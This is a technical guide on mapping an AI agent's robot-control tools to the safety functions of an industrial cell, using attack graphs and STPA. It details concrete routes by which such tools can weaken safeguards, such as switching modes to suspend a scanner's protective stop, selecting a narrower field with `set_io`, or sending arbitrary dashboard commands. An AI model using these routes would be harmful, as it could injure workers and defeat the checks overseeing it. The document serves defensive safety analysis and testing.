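Sorting a driver's interfaces by how they affect safety functions makes a long list manageable and shows which to test first. The table covers the Universal Robots dashboard client, the services in Doosan Robotics' *system Services* and the SICK scanner driver. It leaves out routine interfaces, such as those that read a serial number.

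| Family | Universal Robots | Doosan Robotics | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the safety state | `get_safety_status`, `get_safety_mode`, `get_robot_mode` | `GetRobotState`, `GetLastAlarm` | Field data, `status_overview` |
| Stop or remove power | `stop`, `pause`, `power_off`, `shutdown` | `ServoOff` | None found |
| Clear a stop or restart | `unlock_protective_stop`, `close_safety_popup`, `restart_safety`, `power_on`, `brake_release`, `play` | `SetRobotControl`, `SetSafeStopResetType` | None found |
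| Change the mode | `set_operational_mode`, `clear_operational_mode` | `SetRobotMode`, `SetSafetyMode` | None found |
| Change limits or settings | `load_installation`, `load_program` | `SetRobotSpeedMode`, `ChangeCollisionSensitivity` | Data stream only |
| Pass commands through | `raw_request` | None in this group | None found |

#### Universal Robots

The dashboard client has 40 services. Five work only with PolyScope X, the newest version of the arm's operating software, and two work only with CB3, an older generation of arms. That leaves 33 for the arm in the example cell, assuming it runs PolyScope 5.

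`load_installation` loads a file that holds the arm's settings, including its safety configuration. Universal Robots' command table says that loading fails if the installation requires somebody to confirm the safety settings, which guards against a tool replacing every limit at once by loading a different file. A file with different ordinary settings may still load, and these include the payload, which the arm's safety functions might use. `load_program` belongs in the same group because it also loads the program's installation.

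The services that read the safety state give different levels of detail. `get_safety_status` can distinguish a scanner stop that applies only in automatic mode from a stop by the enabling switch, while `get_safety_mode` reports both as a safeguard stop. An agent with only `get_safety_mode` cannot tell whether somebody has walked into the protective field or a technician has let go of the switch.

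#### Doosan Robotics

Doosan Robotics' `SetRobotControl` service has several effects, selected by a number. The value 2 takes the arm from a safe stop to standby. The value 3 takes it to standby from "safe off", a state in which the motors and brakes have no power. None of the eight values starts from the emergency stop state, but the documentation does not specify which state the arm enters after somebody releases the button. Each value needs its own line in the map because a single entry for `SetRobotControl` would hide these differences.

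`SetSafeStopResetType` determines what happens after a later reset, so the call itself has no visible effect. With the value 1, an arm in automatic mode restarts its program after the reset. An agent could make this call and clear a safe stop hours later, and the arm would start moving without a separate start command. Under ISO 13849-1, a manual reset must not start any movement, so an assessor should find out which stops this setting affects. The documentation is inconsistent about the trigger. The entry for `SetSafeStopResetType` names `SetRobotMode`, but the restart option appears under `SetRobotControl`, so the analyst should plan to test both.

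Other entries leave questions for the maker:

- `ChangeCollisionSensitivity` accepts values from 0 to 100, and the documentation does not indicate which end is more sensitive.
- `SetSafetyMode` offers six modes, including recovery and "backdrive", with little explanation of which protections apply in each.
- `ServoOff` takes a stop type, and "hold" and "emergency" share the number 3. Even with that value it is an ordinary command, so it can't stand in for the emergency stop function.

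The inventory should also include `SetRobotSystem`, which is not in any of the families. It switches the controller between the real robot and a virtual one. An agent or tester who is wrong about that setting could move the real arm while believing it was simulated.

#### SICK

The SICK driver reads measurements from the scanner and publishes them for other programs, such as navigation software. One of its services returns the shapes of the protective and warning fields and the outputs they control. The published interfaces include no service for changing a field.

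The driver does write to the scanner. According to a 2021 changelog entry, it always invokes "changeSensor settings". These settings control the data stream, such as where the scanner sends its measurements and how often. Changing them could leave the navigation software without data, but the scanner evaluates its protective field internally and would still trigger a stop. The map lists the driver's effect on personnel detection as "read", with no path found for any other effect.

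That entry covers only this driver. SICK's own configuration software can change the fields over the same kind of network connection, so a tool that can open its own connections needs a separate check.

### Pass-through interfaces

Some tools accept whatever the caller writes and pass it to another system. Nobody can list the possible commands from such a tool's code, because the code doesn't contain them.

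The simplest example is `raw_request`, which sends any text to the arm's dashboard server. The driver has services for most dashboard commands, but not for `popup`, which is in Universal Robots' table and shows a message on the pendant. An agent with `raw_request` could therefore display text to the person standing at the arm, including false information about whether it is safe to approach. The dashboard server accepts a fixed set of commands, so the entry for `raw_request` should combine the effects of all of them.

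The calls a script can make are much harder to list, because a script is a full program. It can move the arm, switch outputs, set the payload and open network connections, possibly including one to the arm's own dashboard server. *nUR MCP Server*, another server for Universal Robots arms, has a tool called "Send program script" that takes the robot's address and the text of a script. The ROS 2 driver also accepts script if the arm is in remote control mode, according to ROS's *ur robot driver*. It receives the script on a topic, so a tool that can publish to any topic can send it. On PolyScope X, `upload_program` and `update_program` present the same problem because they put whole programs on the robot.

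A shell gives an agent the most access, because an agent that can run commands on a computer in the cell can use every program, stored password and network connection available to its user account. It could send text directly to the dashboard port, bypassing any restrictions in the MCP server or the driver. At least one *nUR MCP Server* tool takes a username and password for SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer, so the analyst should also find out what that login can do on the robot.

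The map should show a pass-through interface as reaching every safety function that the system behind it can affect. The row for a shell on a computer in the example cell's network might be mostly filled, even if the agent only needs the shell to read log files.

If the server's code rejects every command that is not on a fixed list, the analyst can replace the general entry with the commands on that list and add the check to the map as a gate. An instruction in the tool's description, such as "use only for reading logs", is not a reason to narrow the entry, because the server will still run whatever the agent sends.

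## Tracing and testing the paths from tools to safety functions

The inventory shows what each tool can call, and the list of safety functions shows what a call could affect. An analyst can trace the paths between them by eye when an agent has three tools. With more tools, the paths start to depend on one another, because one tool can create the conditions that another needs. A systematic search finds these combinations, and tests then show whether the paths exist on the machine.

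### The map as a graph

A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way links between them. The nodes are the tools, the interfaces they call and the safety functions. A link runs from one node to another if the first can call, set or switch the second. For example, the path from the `brake_release` tool runs through the driver's service of the same name, then the arm's dashboard server, to the holding brakes.

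Each link has an effect and a list of gates. Most links only pass a call along. A link that ends at a safety function has one of the seven effects, and some links open a gate elsewhere in the graph. An argument value that changes the effect needs its own link, so `set_operational_mode` has one link for "manual" and another for "automatic".

The search takes a few lines:

```
open    = gates that are already open
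reached = tools granted to the agent

repeat:
    for each link that starts at a node in reached:
        if all of the link's gates are in open:
            add the node at its end to reached
            record its effect
            add any gate it opens to open
until a full pass adds nothing new

report every recorded effect on a safety function
```

The result covers all the tools together, so to fill in the rows of the map, the analyst keeps the final list of open gates and follows the links again from one tool at a time. The search always ends because the graph has a finite number of nodes and gates. A spreadsheet is enough for a single robot cell.

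Some conditions, such as whether a wire connects an ordinary output to the reset input, can't change while the cell is running. The first map listed that wire as a gate because nobody had checked whether it existed. After checking the drawing, the analyst either adds the wire as a link or leaves it out.

The search never closes a gate after opening it, although gates on a real arm do close. For example, ROS's *Operation modes* explains that remote control mode locks the teach pendant, so nobody can start a movement from it. The search would still report a path that needed both remote control and a person starting the arm at the pendant, even though the two conditions can't hold together. The analyst can strike out such a path by hand, whereas a missing path would be much harder to notice.

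### Attack graphs

This way of searching comes from computer security, where analysts use attack graphs to trace how an intruder could move through a network. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that stores facts, such as that a web server runs a program with a known bug, and rules, such as that an attacker who can send data to such a program can run code on its machine. MulVAL applies its rules until no new facts follow, and only then compares the result with a policy on who may access what. The map needs the same separation, since an analyst should find out what the agent can reach before anyone decides what is acceptable.

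Ou and colleagues tried the program on a network with 700 users, where the workstations had four known bugs. Only one, in an image library, gave an outsider a way in. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted the people who had one. The administrators fixed the image library and left the other bugs, whose fixes would have required a reboot. Similarly, in a robot cell, a drastic command that the agent is blocked from issuing may matter less than a mild one that it can issue freely.

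MulVAL also has rules for features that work as intended, such as shared network folders, because attackers use them. Nearly all the links in a robot cell are of this kind, such as a driver releasing the brakes on request.

The assumption that gates never close again also comes from this field. Ammann and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and it reduces the work from exponential to polynomial in the size of the network, according to *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022). MulVAL needed under 16 seconds for 2,000 machines. The drawback is that such graphs handle the word "not" badly (*Graph models for Cybersecurity*, 2023), though a later extension of MulVAL supports it. For the map, it is simplest to word every gate positively, for example "the mode is manual" instead of "the mode is not automatic".

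Tayouri and colleagues found 38 publications that added rules to MulVAL. More recently, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to AI agents, adding facts that record which tools an agent has, which agents exchange data and which lack a guardrail such as input filtering. In one of its two case studies, the graph traced a malicious link in a travel request through three agents to an itinerary that sent the traveller to a dangerous place. Unlike the map, ATAG also needs a list of known weaknesses in particular language models, so its results change with the model.

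Other researchers describe agents in much the same form:

- *AgentLens* (2026) searches for paths from outside entry points to security-critical operations, and counts a weakness as a real risk only if a path can get past the guardrails.
- *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a tool by the conditions it needs, the conditions it produces and the authorisation it requires. A call adds to the current state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ ∪ *E*, and never removes anything from it.
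- *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) warns that wrappers, plugins and remote MCP tools can hide the links, which is a reason to check an automatic trace by hand.

These methods were built for software, but such paths can lead to safety hardware. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) cites earlier work showing that an attacker on a compromised local network could reach and disable a MiR100 mobile robot's safety system.

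### Who can open a gate

The search depends on knowing which gates the agent can open, so the analyst records who or what controls each one.

| Who can open the gate | Examples | How to treat it in the search |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Operating mode, with `set_operational_mode`; a delay | Open once the agent reaches the tool |
| Other software | A driver's start-up settings; the helper program that powers the arm on | Open, unless something stops the software from opening it |
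| A person at a screen | Remote control mode; the setting that enables the dashboard server; the safety password | Closed, unless somebody has left it open or the agent has the password |
| A person with a key or at the machine | Emergency stop button; reset button; mode key; enabling switch | Closed until a person acts |

It also matters how often a path requires a person to act. A person has to release the emergency stop button after every emergency stop. But remote control mode can stay on for months after one person taps an icon, and once it is on, the need for that tap no longer protects anyone from the agent.

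A person who operates a gate from a screen may not be able to see the robot. Universal Robots notes that an arm with its teach pendant disabled still works with an ordinary screen, keyboard and mouse. If somebody shares that screen over the network, the person using it could be in another building. An agent that can operate a computer might also be able to use the shared screen, and the gate would then belong in the first row of the table.

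A password may protect only one of several routes to the same change. For example, an integrator can set a password for changing the operating mode at the pendant, but the dashboard command for this change doesn't require it. According to Universal Robots, using the command also disables the password. The map should therefore not list this password as a gate on `set_operational_mode`.

A delay is the weakest gate, since the agent only has to wait. The documentation is inconsistent about when the five-second delay on `unlock_protective_stop` applies. In the command table, it applies to every UR protective stop. According to the text above the table, it applies only to a joint that has had more than 50 stops of one type within eight hours, and all other stops can be unlocked immediately. A test in the simulator may show which is correct for the software version in the cell.

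### Remote control mode

Universal Robots' e-Series arms have a single gate that covers many commands. In local control, people can start movements only from the teach pendant. In remote control, other computers can start movements and the pendant can't. Someone must first enable remote control in the arm's settings, and can then switch modes with an icon on the screen.

When the robot is in local control, the dashboard server refuses 11 of its 33 commands. The refused commands include most of those for recovering from a stop, but also the ordinary commands for stopping a program.

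| Commands | Local control | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Load a program or installation | Refused | Accepted |
| Play, stop or pause a program | Refused | Accepted |
| Power on, power off, release the brakes | Refused | Accepted |
| Unlock a UR protective stop, close a safety warning, restart the safety system | Refused | Accepted |
| Set the operating mode, or return control of it to the pendant | Accepted | Accepted |
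| Shut down the robot and its controller | Accepted | Accepted |
| Show a message, read the status | Accepted | Accepted |

Under local control, therefore, an agent can't pause a program through the dashboard server, but it can still shut the whole robot down. It can also change the operating mode, which in the example cell disables the scanner's protective stop.

According to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server e-Series, port 29999*, when the server refuses a command, it returns an instruction to "switch robot to Remote Control mode and reconnect to port 29999". A tester who changes the mode but does not reconnect may get another refusal and wrongly record the path as closed.

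Whether the gate is open in daily use depends on how the integrator starts the ROS 2 driver. In headless mode, the driver sends its program straight to the arm, and e-Series arms must be in remote control for this to work. In teach pendant mode, somebody loads a program at the pendant and presses play before the driver can move the arm. This also works in local control, but a person has to restart the program if it stops. In a headless cell, remote control is on whenever the agent is working, and any tool that can reach the dashboard server can use all 33 commands.

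Remote control mode is also unlikely to be as reliable as a safety function, because the dashboard server passes its commands to the arm's user interface, which is ordinary software. The map can list the mode as a gate, but the analyst shouldn't assign it a performance level unless the maker states one.

### A path through the wiring

Suppose the scanner in the example cell has two approved fields for when the base is parked. The wide field covers everything within the arm's reach. The narrow one leaves out a strip on one side so that a worker can refill a tray there without stopping the arm. The integrator wired one of the arm's ordinary outputs to the scanner's field-selection input so that the arm's program could choose between the two fields.

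`set_io` calls a service in the driver, which passes the new value to a controller for the arm's inputs and outputs. The output then changes the signal on the wire, the scanner changes its active field, and the arm's protective stop no longer covers the strip. The effect is "select", and the path has no gate. Even the software link is easy to miss. In the forum thread *How to controll Digital I/O outputs*, a user couldn't find `set_io` in a list of ROS topics because it is a service.

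Scanner makers try to prevent wrong field selections. SICK's *Operating instructions nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024) describes a field-selection input with two channels that must carry opposite signals. If both channels have the same value, the scanner treats it as an error and stops the machine unless a valid signal follows in time. This catches many broken wires and short circuits, though not all. It does not protect against a deliberate change to the output, because the integrator's wire connects that output to a relay that produces a valid pair of signals for either value.

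SICK also requires the parts that switch the field to have the same safety level as the safety function, which is often PL d. An ordinary output on the arm has no such rating, so this wiring violates the scanner's instructions even without an agent. The mistake might go unnoticed for years with a fixed program, which changes the output only when the programmer intended, but an agent with `set_io` can change it at any moment.

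As with the base's driving fields, switching to the smaller field can make the scanner report a clear area while a person is still standing in the strip. The arm stays stopped until someone presses the reset button, but if they overlook the person in the strip, the scanner will no longer keep the arm from moving.

Even a correct selection can come too late, because somebody may already be standing in the newly active field. For its microScan3, SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) compares the time the scanner needs to switch with the time it has:

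- Time needed: *t*CSR = *t*ID + *t*I, where *t*ID is the input delay that the integrator has set and *t*I is the processing time, 12 ms for a wired input.
- Time available: *t*CSA = (*n* − 1) × *t*S, where *n* is the number of scans in a row that must detect an object and *t*S is the length of one scan.

With an input delay of 40 ms, two scans and 30 ms per scan, the scanner needs 52 ms but has only 30 ms, so the signal must arrive 22 ms early. SICK adds that the integrator must allow for delays before the signal reaches the scanner. A tool call passes through the client, the MCP server, the driver and the arm's controller, so an integrator would struggle to guarantee how long it takes.

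### The example cell in full

The completed map covers the arm's seven safety functions and the agent's six tools. Each tool passes its call straight to the driver. The driver runs headless, so remote control is on, and the arm normally works in automatic mode. Nobody has connected a mode switch, and the integrator has limited the scanner's stop to automatic mode. The wiring drawing shows the wire to the field-selection input and only the hand-operated button on the reset input.

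The letter after each effect is an evidence grade. "D" (documented) means the makers' documents or the cell's drawings describe every link on the path. "T" means someone has tested the path, and "A" means at least one link is assumed. A dash means the analyst found no path, and it counts as assumed unless it has a letter.

| Tool | Emergency stop | Scanner's protective stop | Reset | Speed, force and space limits | Enabling function | Mode activation | Holding brakes |
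|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_safety_status` | Read (D) | Read (D) | – | Read (D) | Read (D) | – | – |
| `set_io` | – | Select (D) | – (D) | – | – | – | – |
| `set_operational_mode` | – | Suspend (D) | – | Select (A) | Select (D) | Select (D) | – |
| `move_arm` | – | Trigger, gated (A) | – | Trigger, gated (D) | – | – | – |
| `brake_release` | Clear, gated (A) | – | – | Clear, gated (A) | – | – | Clear, gated (D) |
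| `load_program` | – | – | – | Feed, gated (A) | – | – | – |

Of the 42 cells, nine have a direct path, six have a gated path and 27 have none. Each entry gives only the first function the path reaches. For example, if `move_arm` makes the arm exceed a limit, the resulting stop also closes the brakes.

The gated paths all need remote control, and some of them have a further gate:

| Path | Gate besides remote control | Who can open it |
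|---|---|---|
| `move_arm` to the scanner's protective stop | None | – |
| `move_arm` to the limits | None | – |
| `brake_release` to the holding brakes | None | – |
| `load_program` to the limits | Manual mode | The agent, with `set_operational_mode` |
| `brake_release` to the limits, after a violation | Somebody has restarted the safety system | A person at a screen |
| `brake_release` to the emergency stop, final steps | Somebody has released the button | A person at the machine |

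The search starts with remote control as an open gate. The first pass finds the nine direct paths and the three that need only remote control. It also finds that `set_operational_mode` can open the manual-mode gate, so the second pass adds the path from `load_program`. The third pass adds nothing, so the agent can use 13 of the 15 paths without anyone's help.

An agent with both `load_program` and `set_operational_mode` can switch the robot to manual mode and load a program together with its installation file, which may contain a different payload. This path is easy to overlook because Universal Robots says loading programs is not allowed in automatic mode, so `load_program` looks harmless in normal operation. The entry is only assumed, because it is unclear whether that restriction covers load commands from the network, and whether the payload affects the limits at all.

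The other assumed entries have more ordinary reasons. A low movement of the arm might break the scanner's beam, depending on where the integrator mounted the scanner. The operating mode might select the 250 mm/s speed limit for manual work. Two of the `brake_release` entries depend on whether the tool can power the arm on. ROS describes the service as powering the arm on automatically, but a newer edition of Universal Robots' command table requires `power on` before the command that releases the brakes. According to the same table, `power on` could itself release the brakes before software release 5.22, so a tool with that name would have had a different entry on an arm running older software.

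Switching the arm to local control would close the six gated paths and leave the nine direct ones open. Four of those nine only read the safety state. The other five come from `set_io` and `set_operational_mode` and include both ways of weakening the scanner's protective stop.

The analyst can also open one closed gate at a time and rerun the search each time. Ou and colleagues did this with hypothetical bugs, to see whether a network would stay secure if a new one were discovered. In the example cell, opening the gate for the emergency stop button adds one path, from `brake_release` to the final steps of the recovery. Anyone who trains the cell's staff should know about this path.

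### One general tool or ten narrow ones

The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can reach. In *OpenRUA* (2026), an agent controls a robot from a terminal with ROS 2's standard command-line programs. It can list the interfaces, publish messages, call services and send action goals without a custom-built interface. The terminal is a single tool, but as a pass-through interface it would fill more of the map than most sets of narrow tools.

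*AgentRob* (2026) instead gives its agent six functions for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Four are movements, including a backflip, and two take and upload camera pictures. Narrow tools can still be dangerous, as a backflip near a person would be. But an analyst can list everything these six functions do, which is impossible with a terminal.

The same comparison works in the example cell. Suppose one server offers ten tools for the loading job, such as `pick_part`, `place_part` and `get_safety_status`, and its code accepts only part numbers and stored positions. These tools could read four of the arm's safety functions and trigger one or two. If `pick_part` also sets the payload for each part, it would add a possible feed path.

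Another server offers only `call_service`. The driver has services behind five of the six tools in the completed map, so this one tool has every path in the table except the two from `move_arm`. It can also call `power_on` and `restart_safety`, so after a limit violation the agent could restart the safety system without a person at a screen. Without anyone's help, `call_service` can clear, select, suspend or possibly feed five of the arm's seven safety functions, while the ten narrow tools can at most feed one.

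Adding narrow tools can make an agent better at its job, but its reach shrinks only when somebody removes the general tools or filters what they accept. In *ROS MCP Server*, for example, Lee and colleagues built their navigation tools on top of the general ones.

### Testing the paths

Documents can be wrong or out of date, so the analyst tests the map first in a simulator and then on the robot. A script should make the calls through the MCP server so that the test includes any checks in the server's code. A language model is a poor tester because it might choose different arguments or refuse a call, and a refusal does not count as a gate.

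Tests of open and closed paths need different amounts of work. One successful call proves that a path is open. A refusal proves only that it was closed at that moment, so the tester should repeat the call in each operating mode, in local and remote control, and after each kind of stop. These are some of the tests for the example cell:

| Call | Conditions | Expected result | Where to test |
|---|---|---|---|
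| `brake_release` | Local control | Refused | Simulator, then robot |
| `brake_release` | Remote control, arm powered off | Depends on the software version | Simulator, then robot |
| `set_operational_mode` | Local control | Accepted | Simulator, then robot |
| `load_program` | Remote control, automatic mode | Refused; accepted after a switch to manual | Simulator, then robot |
| `set_io` | Local and remote control | Scanner changes its field | Robot only |
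| `move_arm`, low position | Remote control | Scanner may stop the arm | Robot only |

The tester should check the result of a command separately from the reply. "Brake releasing" means that the dashboard server has accepted the command, not that the brakes have opened. Status commands can also give misleading replies. On an arm with no password for the operating mode, the command that reads the mode returns "NONE", so the tester has to look at the pendant.

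Before any test on the robot, everyone leaves the area that the arm and base could reach, and one person stands outside it with an emergency stop button. The arm should carry no load and move slowly. Tests that release the brakes should start with the arm in a position where a small drop would do no damage.

The tester uses an object in place of a person to test the scanner. SICK recommends an opaque black cylinder whose diameter matches the scanner's resolution. To test the wiring path, the tester places the cylinder in the strip that only the wide field covers and confirms that the arm stops. Then the script calls `set_io`, and the tester checks on the scanner whether the cylinder still interrupts the active field. If it doesn't, the call has switched the scanner away from the wide field, and somebody needs to remove the wire. SICK requires a thorough check of the scanner after any change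 to its electrical connection, so the tester then repeats the tests with every field.

After a test, the analyst changes the entry's grade to "T" and notes the date, the software versions and the state of the gates. A path with several links keeps its old grade until every link has been tested. A dash can also get a "T" when a test shows that a particular call has no effect, but the grade covers only the calls tested. No entry in the example map has a "T" because the cell is imaginary.

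### The limits of a simulator

Universal Robots' simulator, URSim, runs the arm's operating software on an ordinary computer. ROS's *Simulation* describes it as equivalent to a real arm for the driver. It is well suited to testing gates in the arm's software, such as remote control mode, because nobody can get hurt if a supposedly closed path turns out to be open.

The driver can also run with mock hardware, a much simpler substitute that only imitates the connection to an arm. In this mode, the driver can't confirm that an output has changed, so it reports a failure whenever a program tries to set one. A tester who used mock hardware to test `set_io` would record an open path as closed.

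URSim has gaps of its own because no arm is connected to it. Universal Robots' *Offline Simulator* page for e-Series arms warns that force control is limited, although users can simulate digital inputs. The *Offline Simulator* page for the older CB arms has a longer list: the emergency stop doesn't work, the arm follows every path perfectly, and it never collides with itself or anything else. The gaps matter most for three parts of the map:

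- **Brakes.** A simulated arm has no weight. The simulator can accept a command to release the brakes, but it can't show whether worn brakes hold a load or how far the arm sinks before the motors take over.
- **Wiring.** The simulator has no relay and no scanner. `set_io` would change a value on the screen with no further effect, and the tester might conclude that the output is harmless.
- **Safety hardware.** A simulator can imitate the safety controller's replies, but can't show that the real one cuts the power or how far the arm travels before it stops.

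Hardware tests are also needed because safety functions sometimes don't work as documented. In October 2025, Universal Robots sent its customers a notice titled *Software error interferes with the Emergency Stop's removal of power*. The error affected some e-Series arms and all arms in the newer UR Series. An analyst working only from the manual would have graded the emergency stop's removal of power as documented on those arms.

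## Using STPA to find when a reachable command is unsafe

The completed map shows that the agent can release the arm's brakes. That is an ordinary part of starting the arm, but it is dangerous while a technician is reaching underneath. The engineer therefore has to work out when each reachable command could hurt somebody. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, is an established method for doing this. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

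1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Describe the control structure: who can command what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would not take effect.

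STPA is meant for accidents in which every part works. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not include it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

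### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Hazards describe the whole system, so "brake failure" doesn't qualify, because it is only one possible cause of a falling arm. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten. Four are enough for the example cell:

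| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| H-1: The arm can strike a person before anything stops it | Injury |
| H-2: The arm or its load drops | Injury, damage |
| H-3: A person is trapped and the arm does not move away | Injury |
| H-4: The cell stands idle when it could be working | Lost production |

### The control structure

Three controllers can command the arm in the example cell:

- **The agent** commands the arm through the tools in the completed map. It gets back a reply to each call and can read the safety status.
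- **The safety controller** can stop the arm and cut its power. It receives signals from the scanner, the emergency stop button, the enabling switch and the arm's own sensors.
- **The operator** can press and release the emergency stop button and press the reset button. The operator can see the arm, the pendant and anyone standing nearby.

Engineers usually draw this as a diagram, with commands pointing down and information pointing up. A command line shows only that a controller can send the command, not that it will be carried out. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel may make wrong assumptions about what the others are doing.

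Describing the structure already reveals some problems. The operator cannot tell the agent that somebody is about to step into the cell. The agent receives information about whether a stop is active, but not about where people are. Because `set_io` selects the area that the scanner monitors, the agent can change what the safety controller detects.

### Unsafe control actions for three commands

A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or not long enough. Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the true state of the cell. "The agent releases the brakes when it wrongly thinks the area is clear" also includes the cause of the unsafe action, which belongs in STPA's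 fourth step.

The table covers clearing the scanner's protective stop, selecting its protective field and releasing the brakes. As in the wiring example, only the scanner's wide field covers the strip where a worker refills a tray.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the protective stop (operator, reset button) | Operator does not reset after everyone has left [H-4] | Operator resets while someone is in the strip and the narrow field is active [H-1] | Operator resets before a colleague has stepped out of the arm's reach [H-1] | Not applicable: a single press |
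| Select the protective field (agent, `set_io`) | Agent does not select the wide field before the arm moves over the strip [H-1] | Agent selects the narrow field while the arm is working over the strip [H-1] | Agent selects the wide field after the arm has already reached the strip [H-1] | Agent keeps the narrow field active after the refill, and someone else walks into the strip [H-1] |
| Release the brakes (agent, `brake_release`) | Agent does not release the brakes when the stopped arm is trapping someone [H-3] | Agent releases the brakes while the payload setting is too low for the load [H-2] | Agent releases the brakes before the operator, who has just freed the emergency stop button, has stepped back [H-1] | Not applicable: a single command |

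The agent has no path to the reset button, so the map has a dash in the reset column. The agent can still make the operator's reset dangerous by selecting the narrow field beforehand. An assessor who looked only at the reset column would miss this, because the operator gives the harmful command while doing their job properly.

The map also can't show harm from a call the agent never makes. If the integrator relies on the agent to switch back to the wide field, a crashed agent or a lost network connection leaves the strip unprotected. Taking `set_io` away from the agent would cause the same problem unless something else took over the switching.

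Leveson and Thomas keep entries that an existing protection should catch, though some engineers would leave them out. They keep them because STPA is a worst-case method and the protection might not be working or might not suit the situation. For example, if the agent releases the brakes too early, the scanner might hold the arm still while the operator steps back, but the early release still gets an entry.

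### From a false belief to a constraint

For each unsafe control action, the analyst looks for possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its decision rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it a bad command, or it may be acting on a false picture of the situation. STPA calls this picture the process model and describes its contents as the controller's beliefs.

Take the case where the agent doesn't select the wide field before the arm moves over the strip:

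1. A worker comes to refill the tray. The agent selects the narrow field so that the arm can keep working elsewhere.
2. A few minutes later, the agent calls `get_safety_status`, which reports that no stop is active.
3. The agent concludes that the area is clear. In fact the worker is still in the strip, where the scanner is no longer looking.
4. The agent moves the arm over the strip without selecting the wide field, and the arm hits the worker.

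The status was correct, but it showed only that nobody was in the active field. The agent also had no tool for reading which field was active. A capable model might remember its earlier call to `set_io`, but a restarted agent, or a second one sharing the cell, might have no record of it. An attacker could also falsify the information an agent receives.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar gap in a large automated factory vehicle. Workers could switch off its safety scanners to finish a job, and the next operator might then drive it without knowing the scanners were off. The team proposed a warning light or tone, and feedback from the drive motors so that the vehicle would stop pushing when it hit something.

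A correct command can also fail to take effect. For example, the agent might select the wide field and get a reply confirming only that the output has changed, while a stuck relay leaves the narrow field active.

The analyst then turns the unsafe control action around to get a constraint: "The agent must select the wide field before the arm enters the strip." Nobody can check this for a language model by testing, because there are too many situations in which it might forget. The constraint becomes checkable if it applies to the MCP server's code instead:

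- The server must refuse any movement into the strip unless the scanner reports that the wide field is active.
- The server must refuse to select the narrow field while the arm is in the strip or moving towards it.

To check the first rule, a tester calls `move_arm` with a position in the strip under three conditions. The server should refuse the call when the narrow field is active, accept it when the wide field is active, and refuse it when the scanner's data connection is unplugged. These rules make an accident less likely, but the server is ordinary software with no safety rating. Removing the wire between the arm's output and the scanner would be a better fix.

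### STPA applied to an agent's tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also derives rules from STPA and enforces them outside the model. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that reveals the reason. Each of the three calls would be harmless by itself, and no attacker is involved.

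The researchers use a shortened form of STPA, without a table of the four types of unsafe control action. They list everyone with a stake in the calendar and what each person values, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely news, so the loss is a late notice. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause these losses and write two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user has authorised it, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about every change.

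A model might not follow requirements written in ordinary language, so the researchers restate them as rules about tool calls. Under these rules, event details are private from anyone not attending, and no call to `send_email` may include data that is private from its recipient. Each call to `update_event` must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

Software can apply the privacy rule only if it can identify private data. The Model Context Protocol has optional annotations for tools, but a client can't rely on them. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels of at least three kinds: what a tool can do (such as read or write), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be set to "unsure", in which case the software could prompt the user.

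The rules fall into four tiers. The right-hand column adapts them to the example cell and isn't from the paper.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Possible rule for the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: never allowed | Private data goes into an email | The narrow field becomes active while the arm is in the strip |
| Mustlist: always required | One email to each attendee after an update | Selection of the wide field after each refill, before the arm moves again |
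| Allowlist: allowed without asking | The first notice to each attendee | Reading the safety status |
| Confirmation: a person decides | Including private information | Releasing the brakes after an emergency stop |

The paper's three labels would be too coarse for a robot. `set_io` could switch a lamp or a protective field, and both would count as writing. The effects in the map, such as "select" or "clear", would be more useful labels, with each output labeled separately. Somebody would still have to assign them correctly. People who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without looking, and anyone confirming a brake release has to be able to see the arm.

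Doshi and colleagues tested the design with Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that violate a stated requirement. Without the design's rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules in place it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify people. Alloy checks all sequences up to a chosen size, but not larger ones. The paper shows in a model that such rules can be consistent and still let an agent do its job, but it has no results from a running agent because they had not yet built the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls. For safety-critical settings, they suggest that agents may need very limited autonomy or should not be used at all.

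### An STPA of mobile robots that use AI

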